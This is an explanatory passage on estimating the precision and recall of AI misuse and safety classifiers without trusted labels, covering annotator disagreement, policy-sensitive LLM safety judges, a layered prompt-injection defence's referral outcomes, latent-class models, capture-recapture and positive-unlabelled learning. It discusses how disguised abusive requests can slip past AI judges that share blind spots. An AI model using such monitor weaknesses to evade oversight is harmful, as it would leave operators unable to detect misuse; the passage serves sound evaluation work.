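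Experts can agree well on factual questions. For *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, five security engineers judged whether simulated activity was malicious. They agreed on 94.2% of these decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

Changing the policy can change far more labels than that. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had AI judges assess the same records of agents' behaviour under a strict and a lenient version of a safety policy. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and almost all went from unsafe to safe. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. The judges also made errors when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning, which altered up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond their normal random variation.

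One of the benchmarks they used has separate human labels for a strict and a lenient standard, and the two conflict in about 10% of cases. An operator could also label each case under both standards. Suppose that 80 of the AI service's 600 abusive flags are for crime stories that only a strict reading of the policy forbids. Precision is then 30% under the strict reading and 26% under the lenient one. Reporting both figures is more informative than averaging them, because the difference shows how much precision depends on how strictly the policy is read.

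Much disagreement over offensive or harmful text seems to reflect differences in judgement rather than mistakes. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) reports an analysis of disagreements about a set of tweets, which attributed less than 1% to carelessness, about 15% to missing information, 20% to ambiguous wording and over 65% to subjective judgement. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of toxic comments reviewed their differences and often decided that both answers were correct. They had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

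When harmful cases are rare, two people can agree on most labels and still differ widely on how many cases are harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same set of prompts and AI responses and agreed on 92.57% of them, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other only 103. A classifier that matched the first person's labels exactly would have a precision of at most 64% when scored against the second person's.

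### Majority vote, expert decision or the full spread of opinion

Majority vote is easy to compute and gives every case one label, which suits an operator that must either block an exchange or let it through. It works well against careless mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

Agreement between reviewers is a poor guide to a label's reliability when they share a misunderstanding or hold different values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's ratings to find what that person treated as unsafe. Some people had marked safe replies as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the task was to judge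 only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy did not clearly address. Most demographic groups also considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had called safe.

Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training when labelers misread the task, clearer wording when the policy is vague, and deliberation when labelers' values differ. A majority vote treats all three kinds of disagreement as noise. The causes can be hard to separate in practice, since making a vague rule precise often means choosing between values.

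Expert adjudication makes most sense when the question is factual or the experts have the authority to interpret the policy. Because experts are expensive, operators often send them only the disputed cases. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used several language models to check labels for 32,460 test cases from nine datasets, followed by human adjudication.

The choice of cases to adjudicate can bias the result. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a model that screens prompts for harm, reviewed 1,420 of the model's apparent failures. It concluded that the benchmark had mislabeled 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. The benchmark's annotators may well have been too quick to call prompts harmful, but then some of the prompts that the model was credited with flagging are presumably harmless too, and nobody reviewed those. Correcting labels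 only among apparent failures, as an operator does when it re-reviews only its apparent misses, can raise a classifier's score but never lower it.

Experts don't always agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who assessed the safety of AI responses about mental health disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks. *REFINE* (2026), a system for sorting security alerts, assumes that two analysts may legitimately give the same alert different labels. Having a third expert decide such cases would make the label depend partly on who that expert was.

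The remaining option is to keep the full distribution of judgements. Suppose 60% of reviewers consider each of 100 flags abusive. Precision is 100% using majority-vote labels, but 60% using the individual judgements. If only 40% of reviewers considered each flag abusive, precision would drop to zero by the first measure but only to 40% by the second. The distribution also limits the agreement a classifier can reach, because if a share q of reviewers call a case abusive, the share of reviewers who agree with any single answer can't exceed the larger of q and 1 − q.

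*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes disagreement deconvolution, a method that compares a classifier with each annotator's own stable opinion instead of the majority opinion. This drastically lowered the reported performance of some classifiers. The lower figure better estimates how often individual users will think the classifier is wrong, but it is less useful for judging whether the classifier follows the operator's policy.

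Keeping the distribution of ratings matters most for borderline cases. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. They disagreed most about prompts of middling to fairly high harm, such as one asking which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. Li and colleagues argue that existing safety datasets contain too many clear-cut extremes, which is another case of spectrum bias. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' backgrounds and values explained only about 2% on their own, so balancing the panel by demographic group would not remove most of the disagreement.

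An operator can't collect 100 opinions on every exchange, but it could collect five or ten on each exchange in a random sample of the unclear tier. It should keep the share of reviewers who object separate from the audit weights. A weight of 26% means that about a quarter of the cases are abusive, and further evidence could show which ones. If 26% of reviewers object to a joke, further evidence will not settle whether the joke is abusive.

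### When the classifier itself is unsure

Classifiers can have an unclear tier of their own. Some defences allow a request, block it or refer it to a human reviewer, and an evaluator has to decide whether a referral counts as a detection. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, show how much can depend on that decision. They audited CASCADE, their own defence for AI models that use external tools, on 5,000 texts. In one run, with an optional AI reviewer switched off, the outcomes were:

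| Outcome | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| Referred to a person | 3,269 | 155 | 3,424 |
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 | 1,525 |

If referrals count as detections, recall is 94.77% and the false-positive rate is 11.70%. If only blocks count, recall is 0.80% and the false-positive rate is 1.51%. An evaluator who combined the 94.77% recall with the 1.51% false-positive rate would overstate the defence's performance, because it achieves that pair of figures under neither convention.

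Medical researchers have a stricter convention for unclear test results, called "intention to diagnose". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that an unclear result counts as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. By that rule, CASCADE's recall would be 0.80% and its false-positive rate 11.70%. This seems too harsh for a system designed to refer cases to human reviewers, who may still stop the attack. If reviewers recognised 90% of the referred attacks, they and CASCADE would together stop about 85% of all attacks. An operator probably wants this combined figure most, but the audit did not measure reviewers' accuracy.

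Counting referrals as detections can also hide a real change. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched on the AI reviewer, it turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 1,443 of them correctly. Recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same when referrals and blocks both counted as detections. When only blocks counted, recall rose from 0.80% to 42.28% and the false-positive rate from 1.51% to 4.73%.

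The exact figures are weak evidence of how CASCADE would perform elsewhere. Nearly half the blocks in the first run came from a warm-up period, and the rest came from a filter triggered by words such as "password". About two-thirds of the texts were copies of other texts placed in fixed templates, which made them easier to classify. With referrals counted as detections, recall on distinct texts without templates was 85.84% and the false-positive rate was 21.13%.

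Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the number of cases with each outcome, the referral rate and the precision of the blocks. The referral rate depends on the share of malicious texts, which was 70% in their data. CASCADE referred 68.5% of all the texts but only about 10% of the benign ones. At the same rates, it would send about 100,000 of the AI service's 1,000,000 exchanges to human reviewers.

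## Can several imperfect signals replace a true label?

The corrections for label errors need known error rates, and an operator often has no trusted labels from which to measure them. Latent-class models instead use how often several sources agree, such as reviewers, keyword rules or AI judges, to estimate both the prevalence of misuse and each source's error rates. The models treat the truth about each exchange as a hidden ("latent") variable. The method works well if the sources make their mistakes independently, but that assumption is often false for misuse and is hard to check.

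### The Dawid and Skene algorithm

The best-known method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to measure errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. Suppose three reviewers each label all 2,000 of the AI service's flags. Each has a label sensitivity of 80% and a label specificity of 90%, and they err independently. On average, they produce these (illustrative) counts:

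| Reviewers who mark the flag abusive | Flags | Truly abusive |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 309 | 307 |
| Two | 268 | 230 |
| One | 398 | 58 |
| None | 1,025 | 5 |

The operator sees which reviewers marked each flag, but not the last column. The algorithm fills it in by going back and forth between the labels and the error rates:

1. It takes the majority vote as a first guess at the truth, which makes 577 flags abusive.
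2. It scores each reviewer against that guess. Their sensitivity appears to be 84.5% and their specificity 90.7%, which is slightly too good because each reviewer's own vote helped to decide the majority.
3. It uses those rates to calculate the probability that each flag is abusive. For a flag that two of the three reviewers marked, this is 85%, and for a flag that only one marked, it is 10%.
4. It scores the reviewers again, now counting a flag with a probability of 85% as 0.85 of an abusive case and 0.15 of a benign one. Their sensitivity falls to 82.0% and their specificity to 89.6%.
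5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing. Here they settle at the true values of 80% and 90%, with a precision of 30%.

In symbols, let p be the share of cases that are abusive, and let yᵢⱼ = 1 if reviewer j marks case i as abusive. Step 3 calculates

wᵢ = p Aᵢ / [p Aᵢ + (1 − p) Bᵢ]

where Aᵢ is the chance of that exact pattern of marks if the case is abusive, and Bᵢ is the chance if it is benign. For a case that two of three equally good reviewers marked, Aᵢ = a²(1 − a) and Bᵢ = (1 − b)²b. Multiplying the reviewers' separate chances together like this is only valid if they err independently. Step 4 then updates the estimates for N cases:

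p = Σ wᵢ / N

aⱼ = Σ wᵢ yᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢ

bⱼ = Σ (1 − wᵢ)(1 − yᵢⱼ) / Σ (1 − wᵢ)

Majority vote would have done nearly as well in this example, with a precision of 29%. The algorithm is more useful when some reviewers are much better than others, because it gives the better ones more weight.

The algorithm needs enough sources. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of marks, and since the total is known, seven of the counts are free to vary. This matches the seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two reviewers give only three free counts for five unknowns, so many different answers fit the data equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm with only two AI classifiers. It took its starting values from 400 human labels and assumed that the classifiers were more often right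 than wrong. With so few sources, the results depend heavily on the starting values and that assumption.

The algorithm can also produce error rates of exactly 0% or 100%. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* calls these estimates implausible and traces them to examples in Dawid and Skene's original paper. They are especially likely when abuse is rare, since a reviewer who has seen only six abusive cases may well have caught all six. Bayesian versions avoid such estimates by starting from a weak prior assumption about each rate.

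### Two sources in two groups

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two sources are enough if they label two groups of cases. Their method has three conditions:

- The prevalence differs between the groups.
- Each source has the same error rates in both groups.
- The sources err independently, given the truth.

Two sources produce four patterns in each group, so there are three free counts per group and six across the two groups. The six unknowns are the two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. More generally, R sources and S groups give (2ᴿ − 1) × S free counts and 2R + S unknowns.

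Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district with an estimated prevalence of 2.7% and a sanatorium with an estimated prevalence of 71.7%. Most disagreements between the tests were false alarms in the schools, where few people were infected, and missed infections in the sanatorium, so the two groups supplied different information. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. A separate study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by culture found similar rates, 3.0% for the Mantoux and 3.3% for the Tine.

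The equations always have a second solution, with the labels "infected" and "healthy" swapped. The evaluator has to rule it out by assuming that the tests are better than chance. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, also warn that the method can perform very poorly when the groups have similar prevalences.

An operator could use its flagged and unflagged exchanges as the two groups, since their prevalences are very different. Suppose two AI judges label all 1,000,000 of the AI service's exchanges, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

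| Marked abusive by | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 486 | 424 |
| First judge only | 68 | 9,912 |
| Second judge only | 68 | 9,912 |
| Neither | 1,378 | 977,752 |

If all three conditions hold, solving the equations gives the correct precision (30%), number of missed exchanges (400) and recall (60%). Nobody has to know the judges' error rates beforehand.

But the second condition is unlikely to hold, because abuse that the classifier missed is probably harder for the judges to recognise too. If they recognise 90% of the flagged abuse but only 60% of the unflagged abuse, the method estimates about 176 missed exchanges and a recall of 77%. If the third condition fails, the recall estimate can instead be too low. For example, if one in ten of the benign exchanges that a judge wrongly marks as abuse is always marked by the other judge too, the method treats this agreement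 as evidence of abuse and estimates recall at about 27%.

### When the sources share a blind spot

Suppose that 150 abusive exchanges include 100 plain requests and 50 disguised ones. Two judges each recognise 90% of the plain requests, independently of each other, and neither recognises any of the disguised ones:

| Marked abusive by | Plain | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 81 | 0 | 81 |
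| One judge | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Neither | 1 | 50 | 51 |

Each judge's true sensitivity is 60%. They agree on 132 of the 150 abusive exchanges, or 88%, whereas two independent judges with that sensitivity would agree on only 52%. The second judge marked 81 of the 90 exchanges that the first judge marked, so an evaluator who assumes independence concludes that each judge catches 90% of all abuse and that there are 100 abusive exchanges.

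If the judges treat disguised requests exactly like benign exchanges, their votes are identical to those from a service that really has 100 abusive exchanges and two excellent judges. A third judge that treats disguised requests the same way would not help, and no statistical check on the votes could reveal the missed abuse.

Other kinds of dependence can be detected, but only if there are more free counts than unknowns. Two sources in two groups, or three sources in one, give as many unknowns as free counts, so no check is possible. Four sources in one group give 15 free counts and nine unknowns. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tried the usual checks on about half a million simulated datasets. Each dataset had four tests, and the first two tended to miss the same patients.

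Checks of the model's overall fit detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the datasets. Checks on each pair of tests flagged the pair that shared errors only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests 50% to 65% of the time.

In one simulated setting, all four tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity, and shared errors raised agreement between the first two from 82% to 87%. The model overestimated those two tests' sensitivity, so it predicted their agreement almost correctly, at 86%. But this made its other estimates wrong too, and it predicted 79% agreement between the third and fourth tests when the real figure was 82%. The checks worked as intended mainly when the two independent tests were much more accurate than the other two. They were also weaker at a prevalence of 20% than at 50%, which is discouraging for operators whose prevalence is far below 1%.

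An evaluator who already suspects that two particular signals share errors can add a term for those errors to the model. Each term adds an unknown, so estimating it may require another source or another group.

AI judges are especially likely to share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

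k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's algorithm and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Some of the items were ambiguous, though, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority.

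Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two AI responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company.

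Combining six frontier models with five smaller open-weight ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone, so a higher effective number of judges does not always make a panel more accurate.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find mistakes that judges share. In the example with 150 abusive exchanges, each judge misses 40%. If their errors were independent, both judges would miss the same 16%, or 24 exchanges, but they both miss 51. An operator could discover this only if the trusted set included disguised requests, which the operator would have to find without using the judges.

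Latent-class models can still be useful when independence fails. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

### Training and scoring on the same votes

In weak supervision, developers use many automated rules, instead of reviewers, to label data. For hate speech, one rule might flag slurs, another might measure how negative the text is, and a third might be an existing toxicity classifier. A label model, which works similarly to Dawid and Skene's algorithm, combines the rules' outputs into a probability that each case is abusive. The developers then train a new classifier on those probabilities.

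Scoring the classifier on the same votes it was trained on can make it look much better than it is. Suppose 1,000 of the AI service's exchanges are abusive. The rules mark 800 exchanges as abusive, and 500 of those are. A classifier that learned to copy the rules would flag the same 800, so its precision and recall against the votes would be 100%. Its true precision would be 62.5%, and its true recall would be 50%, because the rules and the classifier both missed the other 500 abusive exchanges.

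A good label model would avoid that mistake by giving each of the 800 exchanges a 62.5% probability of being abusive. But suppose another classifier flags only 400 of them. Its estimated precision would be 62.5% whichever 400 it flagged. Between 100 and 400 of its flags could actually be abusive, so its true precision could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, and its true recall from 10% to 40%.

*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for calculating such ranges when there are many rules. The evaluator can observe how the classifier's output relates to the votes, and the label model estimates how the votes relate to the truth, but these don't determine how the classifier's output relates to the truth. An evaluator could get a single figure by assuming that the classifier's output carries no information about the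 truth beyond what the votes provide, but that would mean assuming the classifier adds nothing to the rules.

The ranges can be wide. For a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics, the method bounded accuracy between 42% and 90%, and the true accuracy was 76%. For spam comments on YouTube, votes from three differently worded prompts to the same language model gave a range too wide to be useful. Adding five better rules narrowed it considerably, while adding random votes did not.

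These experiments also took the share of cases in each class from the true labels of the training data. An operator would have to estimate prevalence some other way, and its recall figures would depend directly on that estimate. If real prevalence were twice the assumed value, the same number of correct flags would mean half the recall.

### Estimating total abuse from overlapping reports

Capture-recapture comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population. An operator can treat its classifier and its users' reports as the two catches. If the classifier catches n₁ abusive exchanges, users report n₂, and m are in both groups, the estimated total is

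N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The AI service's classifier has flagged 600 abusive exchanges. Suppose users report 100 abusive exchanges, 60 of which the classifier also flagged. The estimated total number of abusive exchanges is 600 × 100 / 60 = 1,000, which is correct. Recall is the share of reported abuse that the classifier flagged, 60%.

This assumes that the classifier is as likely to flag reported abuse as any other abuse. Blatant abuse is probably easier for both users and the classifier to notice. If that raises the overlap from 60 to 80, the estimated total falls to 750 and recall appears to be 80%:

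| Reported abuse also flagged | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 1,500 | 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 80 of 100 | 750 | 80% |

The true total is 1,000 in every row. With an overlap of 80, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 71% to 87%, which excludes the true value. Collecting more reports would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of positive dependence is common in disease surveillance. The overlap could also be only 40, for example if users mostly report a kind of abuse the classifier was not trained to detect.

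Mistaken labels also distort these estimates. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20 benign reports that the classifier had not flagged, the number of reported cases would rise to 120 while the overlap stayed at 60. The estimated total would rise to 1,200, and estimated recall would fall to 50%.

Weaver and Collins (2007), in *Fishing for phishes*, used capture-recapture on two collections of reports about phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. They grouped related attempts into scams and counted blocks of internet addresses rather than individual links, partly because phishers alter their links to avoid detection. If both collections listed the same scam under different links, comparing links would miss the overlap, and the estimated total would be too high. Grouping doesn't solve the problem that some kinds of phishing may be more likely than others to appear in both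 collections.

The surest way to make the sources independent is to make one of them a random sample, which epidemiologists call an "anchor stream". *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) points out that the other source then does not need to be representative at all. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) says that few of the people selected for the random sample should refuse testing, and that researchers should tell them they were selected only after voluntary testing has closed for the day, so that the news does not affect who volunteers. For an operator, the anchor stream is an audit sample, which has to be large to include many cases when abuse is rare.

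### Bounds without any labels

Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, calculated limits on precision and recall for malware without knowing any file's true label. They tested AVClass, a tool that sorts malicious files into families with common source code. Here, precision falls when AVClass puts files from different families in one group, and recall falls when it splits a family across several groups. Neither measures whether AVClass can tell malicious files from harmless ones.

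Joyce and colleagues' method relies on the fact that telling that two files are related is often easier than naming their family. They grouped files by peHash, a digital fingerprint based on a file's structure. Files with the same fingerprint almost certainly belong to the same family, but one family can have many fingerprints. They proved that if an evaluator uses these smaller groups in place of the true families, measured precision is at most the true precision and measured recall is at least the true recall.

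Suppose AVClass correctly groups 10 files from one family, but the files have three different fingerprints, shared by 4, 3 and 3 files. Measured against the fingerprints, the group's precision is 4/10 instead of 10/10. If AVClass instead wrongly splits a family of 10 into two groups of 5, its recall for that family should be 50%. But measured recall is 100% if files with the same fingerprint always stay together.

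The researchers applied this to 1,048,567 files. They allowed for up to 10,000 errors in the fingerprint groups by subtracting about one percentage point from measured precision and adding about one to measured recall. With that allowance, AVClass's precision was at least 0.229 and its recall at most 0.895.

The lower limit on precision is very loose, since earlier tests on labelled files measured precision at between 0.879 and 0.954. Joyce and colleagues blame the fingerprints, which often fail to group files from the same family. If every file had its own fingerprint, the upper limit on recall would be 1, and the lower limit on precision would be the number of AVClass's groups divided by the number of files.

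The recall limit is more informative. Reported recall was above 0.895 in three of the five earlier tests, with a high of 0.983. This suggests that their smaller collections of files were unusually easy, but doesn't prove it, because the limit applies to a different set of files.

The limits can also help compare versions of the same tool. AVClass chooses a family by counting votes from antivirus products. When the researchers required the winning family to lead by at least five votes, the lower limit on precision rose from 0.229 to 0.565 and the upper limit on recall fell from 0.895 to 0.780. A higher limit does not prove higher precision, but both limits fell steadily as the researchers scrambled more of AVClass's answers. They advise against comparing different tools this way, because a tool that relied on the same features as peHash would have an unfair advantage.

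An operator monitoring misuse could group accounts in a similar way, for example by shared payment details, to test whether a classifier keeps members of the same fraud ring together. The groups alone would not show which accounts were abusive, so the operator could not use them to bound the classifier's precision and recall.

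## What can be estimated when only confirmed abuse is labelled?

Some operators have labels only for confirmed abuse, such as accounts that the police have named or scams that victims have reported. Researchers call this positive-unlabelled data. An unlabelled case may be benign or unconfirmed abuse. If the confirmed cases are typical of all abuse, the operator can estimate recall from them. To estimate precision, it also needs the prevalence of abuse.

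Most methods make a strong assumption about how cases get onto the list, which Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call "selected completely at random". Let S = 1 if a case is on the list. In symbols,

P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X = x) = c

for every x, so each abusive case has the same chance c of confirmation, whatever it looks like. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still describes this as a standard assumption. It covers only the abusive cases. Benign cases never get a label, so the labels as a whole are missing not at random.

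### Recall from the list, precision from the prevalence

Suppose the AI service has a list of 100 confirmed abusive exchanges, drawn at random from all 1,000 abusive exchanges. Its classifier flagged 60 of the 100, so the operator estimates recall at 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. The operator would need to review roughly 96,000 exchanges in a simple random audit to get an equally precise estimate.

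Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show how to get from recall to precision. Among N exchanges with prevalence p, there are N × p abusive ones, and the classifier flags a share R of those, where R is recall. If θ is the flag rate, the classifier flags N × θ exchanges in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives

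precision = p × R / θ

The AI service's flag rate is 0.2%. With a recall of 60%, precision is 30% if prevalence is 0.1% and 15% if it is 0.05%. The operator can observe the flag rate and estimate recall from the list, but cannot tell from them which prevalence is right.

An evaluator who treated every unlabelled exchange as benign would count only 60 of the 2,000 flags as correct and report a precision of 3%. That figure mostly reflects how many exchanges have been confirmed as abuse. If the police confirmed another 100, measured precision would double to 6%, even though the classifier and the traffic had not changed.

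The prevalence and the flag rate must also describe the same pool. Many methods estimate prevalence only among unlabelled cases, which is lower than the overall prevalence if the confirmed cases came from the same traffic. If the list contained 500 of the 1,000 abusive exchanges, the prevalence among the rest would be about 0.05%. Combining that figure with the flag rate for all traffic would halve the precision estimate.

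The unknown prevalence cancels out when an operator compares the precision of two classifiers on the same traffic, as it did for recall.

### When the list contains benign cases

Reports and investigations can be mistaken, so some cases on the list may be benign. Let β be the share of the list that is truly abusive and f the classifier's false-positive rate. The share of the list that the classifier flags is then

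m = β × R + (1 − β) × f

Jain and colleagues combine this with the flag rate, θ = p × R + (1 − p) × f, and solve for recall:

R = [(1 − p) × m − (1 − β) × θ] / (β − p)

If 10% of the AI service's list is benign and the classifier flagged 60% of the list, true recall is about 67%. Prevalence and the flag rate are so small here that the formula gives almost the same result as dividing 60% by 90%. The classifier hardly ever flags benign exchanges, so having them on the list makes recall look too low.

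This correction assumes that the benign cases on the list are typical of benign traffic. They aren't if they were listed because reviewers wrongly upheld the classifier's own flags. In that case, the classifier flagged all 10 of the benign exchanges on the list and only 50 of the 90 abusive ones. True recall would be 56%, and the correction would have raised the estimate from 60% when it should have lowered it.

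### Where the prevalence comes from

The list and the unlabelled traffic cannot determine the prevalence of abuse by themselves. A second service could have only 500 abusive exchanges, plus 500 harmless ones from novelists and security researchers that look exactly like abuse. With the same list of 100 confirmed cases, its data would be identical to the AI service's, but its classifier's precision would be 15% instead of 30%.

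Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give the general argument. An evaluator can always relabel some of the unconfirmed abuse as benign without changing anything in the data. The data do set an upper limit on prevalence, however. The share of traffic that scores above any cutoff must be at least p times the share of abuse that does, so

p ≤ share of traffic above the cutoff / share of confirmed cases above the cutoff

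Suppose that half of the AI service's 500 highest-scoring exchanges are abusive, and so are all of its top 50. The limit gets tighter as the cutoff rises:

| Exchanges above the cutoff | Share of traffic | Share of confirmed cases (expected) | Upper limit on prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 60% | 0.33% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 25% | 0.20% |
| 50 | 0.005% | 5% | 0.10% |

The last limit equals the true prevalence because there are no benign exchanges above that cutoff. But it is calculated from about 5 of the 100 confirmed cases. If the top 50 happened to include 2 confirmed cases, the limit would be 0.25%, and with 9 it would be 0.06%, which is below the true prevalence. Garg and colleagues therefore choose the cutoff that gives the lowest limit after allowing for sampling error. Their method gives the true prevalence, rather than just a limit, only if nearly everything above some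 cutoff is abusive.

Elkan and Noto estimate prevalence another way. They train a model to predict the probability that a case is on the list, then average its predictions over confirmed cases held out of training. If abusive and benign cases never look alike, that average equals c, the share of abuse that has been confirmed. Dividing the share of traffic on the list by c gives the prevalence. For the AI service, that is 0.01% / 10% = 0.1%. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative cases, the method estimated c at 0.193, when the true value was 0.2.

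The estimate of prevalence is too high if the classes overlap. Suppose every abusive exchange at the AI service had one benign lookalike. The model would predict a 5% chance of confirmation for both, so the operator would conclude that only 5% of abuse was on the list and that prevalence was 0.2%.

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) lists the assumptions that make prevalence identifiable. The strongest is that the two classes don't overlap. A weaker assumption is also enough: that some recognisable group of cases is purely positive, as in the top 50 exchanges above. The weakest on the list is irreducibility, which means that the distribution of benign traffic can't be a mixture that includes the abuse distribution. The second service violates this assumption because its novelists and researchers write exactly what abusers write. *Mixture Proportion Estimation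 Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) proposes a more general condition, but some assumption about the benign cases is always necessary.

Even when the assumptions hold, these methods may be too imprecise for rare abuse. Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, illustrate their estimator on simulated data with a true prevalence of 10%, and it gives 10.68%. An error of 0.68 percentage points is small at that prevalence, but it is almost seven times the AI service's entire prevalence. They also note that few algorithms have been tested at a prevalence of 5% or less.

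An operator that can review a few hundred flags can estimate prevalence more easily by rearranging the precision formula. If precision is 30% in a random sample of flags, recall is 60% on the list of confirmed abuse, and the flag rate is 0.2%, then prevalence is 30% × 0.2% / 60% = 0.1%. This is a form of capture-recapture, and it still depends on the list being a random sample of abuse.

### When some abuse is more likely to be confirmed

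Confirmed cases are rarely a random sample. Victims report the scams they notice, and investigators pursue the cases that look worst. If caught abuse is k times as likely as missed abuse to end up on the list, then

measured recall = k × R / (k × R + 1 − R)

For the AI service, whose true recall is 60% and true precision is 30%, this gives:

| Chance that caught abuse is confirmed, relative to missed abuse | Measured recall | Estimated precision at 0.1% prevalence |
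|---|---|---|
| Half | 43% | 21% |
| Equal | 60% | 30% |
| Twice | 75% | 38% |
| Five times | 88% | 44% |

A longer list would not reduce these errors. If the list came entirely from reviews of the classifier's own flags, measured recall would be 100%.

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, developed a statistical test of the assumption. One of their examples is social-media profiles that users report for harmful content. The test has four steps:

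1. The evaluator trains a model to tell confirmed cases from unlabelled ones.
2. The evaluator adds the highest-scoring unlabelled cases to the list until it is as long as the assumed prevalence implies. This longer list stands in for all the abuse.
3. The evaluator draws many random samples from the longer list and measures how much each one differs from it.
4. If the real list differs more than 95% of the random samples do, the evaluator rejects the assumption.

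With the best of four measures of the difference, the test kept false alarms within the intended 5% on all seven real datasets. When the chance of confirmation depended strongly on one recorded attribute, the test detected this in 57% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. It detected weaker dependence in 24% to 100% of runs. Overestimating the prevalence often caused false alarms, because the longer list then contained too many negative cases.

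The test is poorly suited to rare, disguised abuse. To expand a set of 100 confirmed exchanges to 1,000, the AI service would have to add the 900 highest-scoring unlabelled ones. If the model ranked exchanges about as well as the classifier does, more than half of those 900 would be benign. Disguised abuse would mostly score too low to be included, so the test could not show that the confirmed cases lacked it.

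Comparing lists from different sources is a simpler check. If the classifier flagged 90% of the cases confirmed by investigators but only 50% of those confirmed by victims, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the two lists can't both be random samples of the same abuse. If the figures agree, both lists may still leave out the same cases.

### Modelling how cases get onto the list

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lets the chance that an abusive case is confirmed vary with the case's recorded attributes. This chance is the propensity score, e(x) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X = x). As in importance sampling, a confirmed case with a propensity of e counts as 1/e abusive cases.

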